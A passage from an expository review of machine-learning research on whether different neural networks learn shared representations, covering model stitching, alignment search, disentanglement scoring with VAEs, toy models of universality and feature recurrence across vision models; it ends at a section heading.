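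The models in these studies are also all transformers, despite coming from different families, and their training texts overlap. Evidence from more varied architectures comes mainly from vision, where Huh and colleagues compared 78 models on photographs of places and found that the more capable ones were more alike. But 60 of the 78 were convolutional networks (an older design) trained by contrastive learning, many of them on synthetic images, and 17 were vision transformers trained in other ways. Capability, architecture, objective and data all varied together, so the trend can't be attributed to any one of them.

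Vision models trained on different objectives can still agree. DINOv2, trained without labels, and CLIP, trained with captions, were among the pairs that kept substantial neighbour overlap in Koepke and colleagues' large collections. But the objective also limits what models share. Murphy and Brostow found that label-free vision models such as DINOv2 align with language models in their activations but not in the directions that affect their outputs. In those directions, the neighbour overlap was 0.140, lower than the 0.174 for networks with random layers. These models have no built-in output that names objects, so Murphy and Brostow had to add a simple classifier to make this comparison.

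Across modalities, the best-supported claim is that models share broad categories. Murphy and Brostow's most direct test paired 19 image classifiers that had never received text with 23 language models. A rotation fitted on some class names mapped the directions for other classes from one model to the other. In all 437 pairs, adding the language model's rotated direction for an object inside the classifier raised the score for that object, and the reverse also worked. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it comes from intervening on particular directions. However, the effect was only 20–23% as large as that of the receiving model's own direction, and about two-thirds of the increase in the classifiers also went to closely related classes. The classifiers were also not entirely free of language, because ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English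 words, so English had already determined which distinctions they learned to make.

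## If two models can be stitched together, do they use the same information?

Similarity scores compare two networks' activations but do not test whether either network could use the other's. Model stitching tests this by joining the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another and measuring how well the combination performs. Good performance does not establish that the two networks extract the same information from their inputs, because experiments have found that stitching also works between networks that respond to entirely different properties of an image.

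### How to stitch two networks

The network that supplies the first layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the last layers is the receiver. The researcher cuts both networks, usually after the same layer, freezes all their weights, and trains a small map, called the stitch, between the two halves. The stitch has to be simple, because a powerful map could learn the task by itself and make any sender look compatible.

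The stitch is usually an affine map, y = Wx + b. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a grid with several numbers, called channels, at each position. The stitch is a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same affine map to the channels at every position. For 64 channels on a 7×7 grid, or 3,136 activations, this stitch has 4,160 parameters, while an unrestricted affine map would have almost 10 million. In a transformer, the stitch applies the same affine map to each token's vector.

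After training the stitch, the researcher compares the combined network's accuracy on test inputs with the receiver's own. The difference is the stitching penalty, and a penalty near zero counts as success. If the receiver scores 95% alone and 94% with the sender's first layers, the penalty is one percentage point.

There are two main ways to train the map. Let s(x) be the sender's activations at the cut for input x, and r(x) the receiver's. Direct matching chooses W and b to make Ws(x) + b as close as possible to r(x) on average. It needs no labels, and ordinary least squares gives the exact solution. Task training adjusts W and b until the combined model gives the right answers, meaning either the true labels or the receiver's own outputs. Direct matching has to reproduce everything in the receiver's activations, including parts that its later layers ignore, while task training can produce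 any activations that lead to the right answer.

### The case for shared representations

Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the technique in 2015. Their stitched networks often came close to the originals' accuracy, and early layers worked even when the sender had learned a different task. For example, some early layers of a network trained on photographs of places were compatible with AlexNet, which classifies objects. This suggested that early layers learn fairly general features.

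Two groups returned to the idea in 2021. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues stitched pairs of convolutional networks that had the same architecture but different seeds. When they trained the stitches on the task, most stitches on ResNet-20, a small image classifier, were nearly as accurate as the receiver, and the worst reached 80% of its accuracy. Direct matching did much worse and failed completely at several layers. Stitches between networks trained on ImageNet and on a collection of celebrity faces also lost surprisingly little accuracy. Csiszárik and colleagues described these results as lower bounds, since training may miss a better map.

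Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, joined a wider range of networks:

- Networks with different seeds, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had penalties of at most about 3 percentage points. Networks trained on separate halves of the data gave similar results.
- Networks trained on ImageNet without labels could replace the early layers of one trained with labels, at a penalty of at most about 5 points.
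- When the sender had learned only to separate animals from objects, the first half of its layers worked as well as those of a network trained on all ten classes.
- A sender trained on 25,000 images improved a receiver trained on 10,000.

They contrasted a "snowflakes" scenario, in which every successful network has its own incompatible internals, with an "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. The second name comes from Tolstoy's line about happy families. Their results seemed to favour the Anna Karenina scenario.

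As a control, they stitched in an untrained sender. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, so the stitch wasn't simply learning the task. They also assumed that two networks with the same architecture but very different internal representations would fail to stitch. Most of the later criticism concerns this assumption.

### Late layers in early positions

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) found in *Model Stitching* that small ResNets could reach high accuracy even when the stitch fed a late layer of the sender into a much earlier layer of the receiver. This is odd because early layers usually respond to general patterns such as edges, while late layers of a classifier mostly encode the image's class.

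Balogh and Jelasity (2025), in *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, turned this oddity into a test. A sensible similarity measure should rate a layer as more similar to itself than to the other layers of the same network. Direct matching identified the right layer every time, but task training did so in only 64% of cases for ResNet-18 and 24% for a small vision transformer. In a second test, which was to find the corresponding layer in a network with a different seed, task training succeeded in 35% of cases for ResNet-18 and 10% for the transformer, where guessing among the 12 layers would succeed about 8% of the time.

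To find out why, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from abnormal ones. In one ResNet-18, feeding the output of the eighth block into the position after the first block preserved all of the network's accuracy. But the detector separated the stitched activations perfectly from the normal ones, so the receiver was classifying correctly from activations that no photograph would ordinarily produce in that layer. With direct matching, accuracy was high only when the activations also looked normal.

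### A digit model that classifies colours

These results show that task training can exploit a receiver in unnatural ways, but the sender and receiver had learned the same task from the same photographs. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested networks known to rely on different information.

One experiment used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The receiver learned to name the digit while the background colour varied at random, and the sender learned to name the colour while the digit varied at random. The stitch used images in which each digit always had its own background colour, so either cue was enough to identify the digit. At every layer tested, the stitched model was more accurate than the receiver alone.

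This experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the digit's shape passed through the colour network unused and reached the receiver. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits. They trained a new sender on plain patches of colour, took a receiver trained on grey digits, and trained and tested the stitch on colour patches alone. The receiver's accuracy on digits was 99.0%, and the stitched network's accuracy on colours was 100% at every layer.

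An untrained sender also reached 100% with the one receiver Smith and colleagues tested, so the sender did not need to have learned anything about colour. They then replaced the sender with noise. They created a random point in activation space for each class, scattered thousands of samples around it, and stitched these clusters into the receiver. This worked for digit networks and for most layers of a large ImageNet classifier.

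The table shows their results with larger networks. In the birdsong experiment, the sender processed photographs from ten ImageNet classes, and the receiver had learned to recognise ten kinds of bird from recordings. A "Stylized" network was trained on images whose texture no longer predicts the class. This encourages it to use shape, whereas ordinary ImageNet networks rely heavily on texture.

| Sender and receiver | Accuracy at the earliest cut | Before the third block | Before the fifth block | Before the final layer | Accuracy to match |
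|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs into birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4% | 61.5% | 70.4% | 74.3% | 60.2% |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

The photographs matched the birdsong network's accuracy only at the last cut, so this result is weaker than the noise result, which holds over much of the network.

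In another experiment, Smith and colleagues cut a digit network and stitched it back to itself, but shifted all the labels by one, so that an image of a 0 had to produce the answer "1". The stitching also worked in the later layers. The original network must represent 0 and 1 differently to tell them apart, but the stitch could use the representation of one in place of the other.

These experiments show that a low penalty is weak evidence of shared cues, since a stitch can succeed whether or not the networks share them. They don't prove that the networks Bansal and colleagues compared relied on different cues. Most of the experiments also depart from the original method, because the stitch learns a different task from the one the receiver learned.

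### Why the stitch succeeds

An example with two classes shows how a colour can stand in for a digit. Suppose the sender's activation is a single number u, which is 1 for red patches and 0 for green ones. The receiver's last layers output "7" if their input v is above 3, and "1" otherwise. In normal use, v depends on the shape of the digit. The stitch v = 6u maps red to 6 and green to 0, so the receiver outputs "7" for every red patch and "1" for every green one. If the stitch was trained on those labels, its accuracy is 100%.

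The same trick works with more classes. If ten tight clusters have centres in general position (roughly, no centre is redundant), the centres span nine dimensions, and an affine map can send them to any ten points. A 1×1 convolution has less freedom because it applies the same map at every spatial position, but it only has to send each cluster somewhere that the receiver's later layers assign to the right class.

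Smith and colleagues tested this explanation by spreading out the noise clusters. The stitched digit network scored 99.7% with a radius of 0.5 and 96.0% with a radius of 1.0, compared with 98% for the original network on digits. Adjusting the noise alone could therefore make the sender look better or worse than the receiver's own first layers.

Clustering also explains the earlier puzzles. Late layers of a classifier group images by class, which makes them easy to stitch almost anywhere. An untrained network leaves plain colours separable but does not neatly group photographs of cats and ships. This would explain why Bansal and colleagues' control failed while the untrained colour sender succeeded.

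It also undermines the idea that a stitch can show which of two representations is better. On the coloured digits, a colour-only sender raised the accuracy of a digit receiver from 97.8% to 99.9%, and a digit sender raised the accuracy of a colour-only receiver from 68.6% to 98.5%. If these gains showed that the sender's first layers were better, each network's first layers would have to be better than the other's, which is impossible.

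In the cow photographs, a network that responds to grass could therefore stitch perfectly into one that responds to the animal's shape. As long as every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand, the stitch can convert the first network's activations for grass into the second network's activations for a cow's body.

### Training the stitch on what the sender ignores

One way to distinguish these networks is to compare what they ignore. A grass detector responds the same way to a cow on grass and to an empty field, while a body detector doesn't. In *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) built this comparison into how they train the stitch.

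For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust its pixels until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for the original image. The two images are identically represented inputs, meaning that the sender responds to them in the same way even though they may look completely different. The stitch is trained on these synthetic images, with the receiver's own response to each one as the target, and tested on ordinary images.

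Suppose the sender measures grass, g, and the receiver measures body shape, b. Both are 1 for photographs of cows and 0 for photographs of camels, so the map b = g is perfect on ordinary photographs. Suppose we then replace each photograph with a synthetic image that has the same g but is otherwise noise. The receiver's b no longer depends on g, and might average 0.5 for both groups. The best map is then b = 0.5 for every input, which does not distinguish cows from camels. If the sender had also measured body shape, the synthetic images would have kept the right b, and the map b = g would still have worked.

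This only works if the training targets come from the receiver, whether through direct matching, its outputs or its activations in later layers. Training on the true labels would miss the difference, because the synthetic image has the same label and nearly the same sender activations as the original.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into one receiver, a CIFAR-10 classifier. The senders were the classifier itself, a copy trained with another seed, a network whose features were learned without labels, and a network trained on images with coloured pixels that indicated the class. The last network performed barely above chance on ordinary images, so it relied on the pixels. Standard stitching still gave it high agreement with the receiver in the deep layers. With the synthetic images, its agreement quickly fell to chance. The other senders lost less agreement, with larger losses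 for those whose training differed more from the receiver's.

In another experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues used coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training, and measured how much agreement fell when they moved the pixel patterns to the wrong classes. Under standard stitching, agreement fell considerably, so the stitch itself had learned a shortcut that neither network had learned. Training the stitch on the synthetic images greatly reduced this effect, often to nearly zero.

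Standard stitching had suggested that robust networks, which are trained on images altered to cause mistakes, work in much the same way as ordinary networks. The new method revealed clear differences between the two, and robust networks agreed with each other more than networks in any other pairing did.

But a low score is harder to interpret than the shortcut experiment suggests. The synthetic images begin as noise, and two networks may respond differently to them while relying on the same properties of real photographs. This may partly explain why ordinary networks with different seeds agree less under this test. Athanasiadis and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of functional similarity to check the scores against. In one large transformer, a version of the method failed to stitch the network to itself.

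A high score has limits too, because two networks that had learned the same pixel shortcut would ignore the same information and should therefore pass the test.

### When a stitch fails for the wrong reason

Stitches can succeed too easily, but Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* that they can also fail when the networks are compatible. They studied large vision models that differ in both data and objective, mainly DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SigLIP2, trained on images with text. Their stitch was a small two-layer network, which is more flexible than an affine map.

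Two models can look incompatible because of how the stitch between them was trained. Mai and colleagues joined the second layer of DINOv2 to the rest of SigLIP2 and tested the combination on a difficult set of satellite images. Training the stitch only on the task gave 25.1% accuracy, while a simple classifier on top of the complete models scored 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP2. Keeping the same models and cut, they then trained the stitch in two stages, first to make the combination's final features match those of SigLIP2 and then on the task. Accuracy rose to 51.7%.

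The first attempt failed because the training signal had to pass through many frozen layers to reach a randomly initialised stitch. Direct matching at the cut made the activations there very similar, but the receiver's later layers could amplify the small remaining errors into large differences in the final features.

The two-stage stitches often outperformed both original models, which might have been due to the extra trainable layers. To check this, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of stitch into each model by itself. The combinations of two models still did better, so the researchers concluded that the models have complementary strengths. This is good evidence that the two models are compatible, but it counts against the idea that they contain the same information, since combining them would then bring little improvement.

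### Swapping variables instead of layers

A stitch replaces all of the receiver's activations at the cut. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) introduced a method that exchanges only the part of the activations that affects behaviour, in both directions between the models.

For each network, the method learns a rotation Q, with an overall scale, that gathers the relevant information into a few coordinates. Let h₁ and h₂ be the activations of the two networks, and let D be a matrix that keeps those coordinates and sets the rest to zero. If the networks have the same width, the new activations for the first network are

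h₁′ = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D)Q₁h₁ + DQ₂h₂].

The method rotates both sets of activations, replaces the relevant coordinates of the first with those of the second, and rotates the result back. Grant tested this on networks that read a series of symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. Suppose the first network has counted five symbols and the second three. After rotation, their activations might be (5, 0.3) and (3, −0.8), where the first number is the count and the second is irrelevant. The swap gives the first network (3, 0.3), so it should now produce three responses. The method also swaps activations between different runs of the same network, which discourages it from transferring irrelevant information. Its score is the accuracy in the worst direction of transfer.

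This is a stricter test than stitching. In recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the sequence from one symbol to the next, swaps needed about four coordinates to work well, while a one-way stitch was nearly perfect with two. Grant explains that a stitch can draw on parts of the sender's activations that have no effect on the sender's behaviour. The stitch also needs to produce only one workable activation for each outcome, and doesn't have to account for the normal variation in the receiver.

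The method also found differences that similarity scores missed. Recurrent networks and transformers had fairly similar internal activations on the counting task according to two standard scores, but swaps between them mostly failed. This makes sense because the recurrent networks store a running count, while the transformers recompute it from the earlier symbols at each step. Recurrent networks could also differ from each other when some had to repeat the count exactly and others had to round it or give its remainder after division by four. Each network had an identifiable number variable, but these variables did not transfer fully between tasks, which shows that two networks can track the same quantity and encode it differently.

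Most of these tests involve small networks and simple tasks. In one larger test, Grant fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to be toxic or non-toxic. Exchanging activations worked better between two toxic models than between a toxic and a non-toxic model, but it did not work significantly better between two non-toxic models.

Swapping might also fail to distinguish the colour network from the digit network. Both may have a variable for the class in their late layers, which one computes from colour and the other from shape. If colour and digit always go together, exchanging that variable could work in both directions. The test would then correctly show that the networks share a variable that controls their answers, but not that they compute it from different properties of the image.

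### What success and failure show

A successful stitch shows that the sender's activations separate the classes on the tested inputs, in a form that a simple map and the receiver's later layers can use. Smith and colleagues call the stitch and receiver together "a complex but fixed probe". Like any probe, they can show that information is available, but not what it is about or whether the sender uses it. Success also doesn't identify any shared feature, since the map can mix the sender's features or discard most of them, so it is poor evidence that a particular feature recurs.

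A failed stitch can be more informative than a successful one, but only after some checks. Balogh and Jelasity still consider task training suitable for showing a lack of similarity, because it has so much freedom to find a map that works. But Mai and colleagues' results show that it can miss such a map even when one exists. A failed stitch is persuasive if the same procedure can stitch each network to itself, several starting points and training methods give the same result, and the sender is accurate enough on the task. The Stylized network may have failed to stitch into the ImageNet one because it was much less accurate to begin with.

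To find out which information a stitched network relies on, researchers have to separate cues that went together in training. If a stitch was trained on digits that each had their own background colour, they can show it a 7 on the colour that went with 0. If it answers "0", it is relying on colour. Athanasiadis and colleagues ran a similar test by moving the coloured pixels to the wrong classes. Such tests are easiest when researchers have made the data themselves and know every factor that went into it.

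## Does agreement pick out the true factors when they are known?

Artificial data with known factors also let researchers check whether the features that several networks share match the true factors. In the largest such test, agreement between networks predicted how well they had recovered those factors. Other work then explained this result in a way that considerably weakens its support for the proposal.

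### What the images alone can't settle

Most of these tests use simple pictures. The dSprites collection has 737,280 images, each showing one shape, with one image for every combination of shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. Shapes3D shows an object in a room and varies six factors, including the colours of the floor, the wall and the object.

The networks are variational autoencoders (VAEs). An encoder compresses each image into a few numbers, called latents, and a decoder learns to rebuild the image from them. The encoder adds random noise to each latent, and training penalises it for passing on too much information. A β-VAE multiplies this penalty by a constant, β. The network is trained without labels for the factors. Its representation is disentangled if each latent tracks a single factor, such as size.

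Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee to recover the true factors from the images alone. Suppose that an object's size s and brightness b are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The mixtures u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2 are then also independent and standard normal. Drawing u and v first and calculating size and brightness from them would produce exactly the same distribution of images. A network that perfectly disentangles s and b completely entangles u and v, and it is impossible to tell from the images which pair was drawn first. The theorem extends this to any set of two or more independent continuous factors, which can always all be mixed together in infinitely many ways without changing their joint distribution.

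Disentanglement can still work in practice, but only if the training method favours some solutions over others (an inductive bias) and that bias suits the data. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods and seven datasets. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors.

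Agreement might provide one. If a method's bias leads towards a single disentangled solution, the runs that reach it will resemble each other, while the failed runs can mix the factors in any number of ways. The theorem still applies, though, because comparing networks adds no information about which world made the images, so agreement can identify the true factors only with the help of the method's bias.

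### Scoring networks by their agreement

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure called Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR):

1. Train networks with several settings, using many seeds for each.
2. Pair each network with others that have the same settings but different seeds.
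3. Score each pair by how well their latents match one to one.
4. Give each network the median of its pair scores.

In the third step, the researcher runs the same images through both networks and measures how similar each latent in one is to each latent in the other. The measure ignores sign, since one network may encode size from small to large and the other from large to small. If r is a latent's highest similarity to any latent in the other network, and T is the sum of its similarities to all of them, that latent contributes r²/T. The pair's score is the average contribution, leaving out latents that carry almost no information.

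If both networks have one latent for size and one for brightness, each latent has a similarity of 1 with its counterpart in the other network and 0 with the other latent there, and the pair scores 1. If the second network encodes the mixtures u and v instead, every similarity is about 0.71, so each latent contributes 0.5/1.41 and the pair scores 0.35. CKA, the similarity measure that ignores rotations, would give this pair a perfect score.

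Duan and colleagues applied UDR to 5,400 networks of six types. For the two datasets with fully known factors, they compared its rankings with those of four measures that use the true factors. One of these, the mutual information gap (MIG), takes the two latents that contain the most information about each factor and measures how much more the first contains than the second. It is 1 if each factor has a latent that fully determines it and no other latent contains any information about it.

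The average rank correlation between UDR and the four measures was 0.54, or 0.60 when the paired models could also have different settings. The four measures' average correlation with each other was only 0.67, so UDR did nearly as well as could be expected. However, its correlation with MIG ranged from 0.37 to 0.81 depending on the type of network, the dataset and the version of UDR.

Some of the mismatch may come from flaws in the other measures. Colour, for example, can be split into hue and saturation or into red, green and blue, and a measure based on one description penalises a network that has learned the other. In one comparison, a measure based on the true factors gave two networks similar scores, 0.774 and 0.751, although the first visibly mixed its factors. UDR scored the first network lower, at 0.444 compared with 0.607 for the second.

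This is good evidence that agreement can be informative, although UDR ranks whole networks rather than single features. Agreement is much less reliable for detecting factors that a network has failed to learn. Duan and colleagues warn that networks that learn only some of the factors often score higher than networks that learn them all.

In *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020) used UDR to steer training, repeatedly dropping networks with low scores and continuing from those with high ones. The resulting networks agreed strongly, with a UDR score of 0.899, but their MIG was only 0.198. They had consistently separated the factors that change the image most and failed to learn the others. Estermann and colleagues then restricted the data to images in which the learned factors hardly varied, and new networks trained on those images learned the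 missing factors. A test based on recurrence in the first set of networks would have counted against these factors even though they were real.

### Why the networks agree

*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) explains why VAEs disentangle at all. Rotating the latents doesn't change the ideal VAE objective, but in practice the encoder adds noise to each latent independently, so some rotations give a lower loss than others.

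Suppose that one unit of size changes the image by 4 and one unit of brightness changes it by 1, in perpendicular directions in the space of pixels. If the network has a latent for each, and their noise has variances σ₁² and σ₂², the noise adds an average squared error of

16σ₁² + σ₂²

to the rebuilt image. When the variances are small, the information penalty depends mainly on their product, so let us fix that at 0.0001. The best choice is then to give size a variance of 0.0025 and brightness a variance of 0.04, for a total error of 0.08. If the latents encode the mixtures u and v instead, the error is 8.5(σ₁² + σ₂²), and the lowest it can be is 0.17. Mixing the factors more than doubles the error, so training tends to separate them.

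Nothing in this calculation refers to the true factors. Rolínek and colleagues show that training pushes the decoder to make different latents change the image in perpendicular directions, at least for small changes in the latents. This closely resembles principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that describes data by perpendicular directions, starting with the one along which the data vary most. The true factors emerge only if they line up with those directions. The paper's title calls this an accident because designers probably chose independent noise to make the mathematics easier.

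Suppose we change the example so that size and brightness both change the image by 4. Separate latents and mixed latents now produce the same error, so training favours neither. If we then add a pattern in a corner of every image, with a strength that depends on s + b, the mixed latents u and v produce the lowest error, however faint the pattern is. Networks with different seeds would tend to agree on these mixtures, even though size and brightness still determine everything in the picture.

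### A small change to the images

In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) made a similar change to dSprites and Shapes3D. They trained a β-VAE several times and picked the most disentangled and the most entangled model. Another network then learned to alter the images slightly to make them easier to rebuild from the entangled latents and harder to rebuild from the disentangled ones. The alterations depended only on the true factors, which stayed the same. As a control, the researchers added random noise of the same maximum size.

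The table gives the average MIG on Shapes3D over ten seeds. The first four methods are VAEs. The last, permutation contrastive learning (PCL), is not a VAE and learns from how the factors change over time.

| Method | Original images | Altered images | Images with random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| TC-β-VAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| Slow-VAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
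| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The alterations hurt every VAE but not PCL. Slow-VAE's failure is the most surprising, because Slow-VAE also uses information about time and has been proven to recover the true factors under certain assumptions. The results on dSprites are less clear, because random noise sometimes did as much damage as the alterations. FactorVAE's score, for instance, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 with the alterations and to 0.16 with the noise.

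The correlation between UDR and the true factors therefore depended on a bias that the VAEs shared. The bias made them agree, and it led them to the true factors because it happened to suit the images. MIG compares each network with the true factors, not with other networks, so the table doesn't show whether the VAEs still agreed after the alterations. But Rolínek and colleagues' theory suggests that many would, because Zietlow and colleagues designed the altered images to favour one particular mixture. UDR would then give high scores to networks that had all made the same mistake.

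Duan and colleagues limit their claim to "non-adversarial" datasets, but researchers can't check this condition without knowing the factors. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the convenient structure. Adding more VAEs, even of different types, wouldn't help. A match between a VAE and a PCL network would be more persuasive, since the alterations show that PCL doesn't depend on the same bias.

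### Agreement on language model activations

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) have since applied UDR to language models. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, they used it to choose settings for a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Their method describes the difference between two texts' activations as a sum of a few directions, one for each concept that changed. They proved that the method recovers the right directions, up to order and scale, under several assumptions, including that the model represents concepts linearly and that, for any two concepts, some pairs of texts differ in the first but not the second.

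The researchers trained the autoencoder with five seeds for each setting and matched the learned concepts in all ten pairs of runs. The agreement score was the median correlation between matched concepts. In the two datasets whose results they plotted, settings with higher agreement typically recovered the labelled concepts better.

How well the chosen settings worked depended on the data. With activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, the average correlation with the true concepts was 0.90 on a simple dataset with two correlated concepts, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary SAEs. On prompts about refusing requests, the correlation was only 0.62, against 0.61 for the best ordinary SAE and 0.90 for a probe trained on the labels. Agreement can therefore help researchers choose among settings, but it does not show that the best setting recovers the right concepts.

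### When many solutions are correct

With VAEs, the solution that the models share may not be the true one. When a task has many true solutions, a correct feature can be missing from most networks.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks that learn the rule for combining any two elements of a group, a type of mathematical structure. One example is the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Another example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7.

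The clock is the easiest way to see how the networks do it. A network can turn each number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the network can score each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is correct. This works for every k from 1 to 56, so there are 56 correct versions, and a network needs only a few of them. For other groups, matrices take the place of angles. Each correct way of assigning matrices to the elements is called a representation (in a special mathematical sense), and every group has a fixed list of basic ones.

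Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups with four seeds each, and another 50 networks on the five-card shuffles. They concluded that all the networks used this general algorithm. They also checked this with interventions. In one network, removing the main representation's contribution to the output raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.23, which is worse than random guessing.

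However, the networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. The five-card shuffles have six basic representations, not counting a trivial one. Two were common across the 50 seeds, three were less common, and one never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, in which networks share general principles. In strong universality, they would share the specific features.

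How often a representation recurs partly reflects how easy it is to learn. It can't reflect how real the representation is, because all six are equally genuine properties of the shuffles. One of the two common ones records only whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or an even number of swaps, which narrows the answer to 60 of the 120 possibilities. Networks learn it early, although it generalises poorly by itself. A test that treated rare features as artefacts would keep this representation and reject several others that are equally genuine.

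The other half of the proposal does better here, because what the networks share is the structure of the task. But this is a very favourable case. The training examples contain no errors and no misleading cues like the grass under cows, so a shared artefact would have had few possible sources.

### Good predictions without the law

People often expect networks to share real structure because they think accurate prediction requires it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

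Under Newton's law of gravity, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like this, Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. Three left out the distance. When the researchers repeated the test with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

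The experiment shows that a network can predict orbits extremely well without generalising according to the law behind them, although it doesn't measure agreement between networks. Kepler similarly predicted orbits from their elliptical shape decades before Newton explained that shape. Many accurate networks could therefore share useful regularities without any of them having learned the law.

The test shows only how the transformer adapts to a new task, so some direction inside the model might still track the force. Other designs may also do better. Vafa and colleagues cite a graph neural network that recovered the law of gravity, with Newton's laws of motion built into its architecture. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the transformer failed and likewise connects what such models learn to their inductive biases. If someone compared that graph network with a large group of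 ordinary transformers, the feature that tracked the force might well be one that the models did not share.

Vafa and colleagues' other experiments come closer to a test of agreement, because they compared five architectures. In one, a marker moves along a row of five squares, and the network predicts the next move from the moves so far. The marker can't go left from the first square or right from the last, but every move is legal from the three squares in between. In the other, the network predicts moves in the board game Othello. All five architectures predicted legal moves about 90% of the time in Othello and 100% of the time on the row of squares.

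To see what the networks had learned, the researchers gave every position a random label of 0 or 1, trained the networks further on a small sample of these labels, and looked at how they labelled the rest. All five architectures were more likely to give two different positions the same label if the same moves were legal in both, whereas a network that relies on the exact position should treat them as unrelated. Networks trained to reconstruct the Othello board often produced a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves.

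All five architectures tended to group positions by their legal moves. This grouping reflects a real property of the positions, and its recurrence correctly suggests that it isn't a quirk of one architecture. But legal moves only summarize the board, and the networks probably share the grouping because they all learned to predict the next move. Training a network to predict something that depends on the rest of the board, such as which player has more pieces, could reveal the task's influence.

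## Are shared features more meaningful than unshared ones?

The true factors behind real photographs and text are unknown, so researchers compare shared and unshared features on properties they can measure, such as whether people can tell what a feature responds to, whether it matches brain activity, and how much of the model's activity it accounts for. In vision models, shared features are much easier to interpret and match brain activity better. In language models, the features that recur most reliably tend to be simple, such as a feature for a single word. Neither finding shows directly that shared features track variables in the world.

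### Matching features one to one

To measure recurrence, researchers first have to decide which feature in one model corresponds to which feature in another. The obvious rule is to pair each feature with the most similar one in the other model, but then several features can end up with the same partner. Suppose model A has features for animals and farms, and model B has features for cows and open fields. The animal feature has a similarity of 0.8 with the cow feature and 0.3 with the field feature. For the farm feature, the similarities are 0.7 and 0.5. The obvious rule pairs both of model A's features with cows and leaves fields without a partner. One-to-one matching uses the pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing animals with cows and farms with fields gives 1.3, while swapping the partners gives 1.0, so the farm feature scores 0.5 instead of 0.7.

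Mahner, Roth and colleagues used this kind of matching on 162 vision models in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They gave each model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and recorded the activations in its second-to-last layer. For every pair of photographs, they turned the distance between the activations into a similarity between 0 and 1. They then approximated each model's table of similarities with 50 dimensions:

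Sᵢⱼ ≈ wᵢ₁wⱼ₁ + wᵢ₂wⱼ₂ + … + wᵢ₅₀wⱼ₅₀

Here Sᵢⱼ is the similarity of photographs i and j, and wᵢₖ is the nonnegative loading of photograph i on dimension k. Two photographs of dogs might be similar because both have high loadings on a dimension for animals. Each dimension is a feature in the sense used so far, since it assigns every photograph a number. Because all the models received the same photographs, researchers can compare the loadings directly, even if the models have layers of different sizes.

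Mahner and colleagues matched each model's dimensions one to one with those of every other model and used the squared cosine between the loadings as the raw score. They corrected for chance as Gröger and colleagues did, by shuffling the photographs in one model and rescaling the scores. A dimension's recurrence score is its average corrected score across the other 161 models.

The scores ran from almost zero to 0.54. Repeating the factorisation on the same model gave a median score of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions differed noticeably between models. Matching each dimension to its most similar partner, instead of one-to-one, left 43% of dimensions without a match but changed the ranking little (rank correlation 0.978).

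### Which dimensions made sense to people

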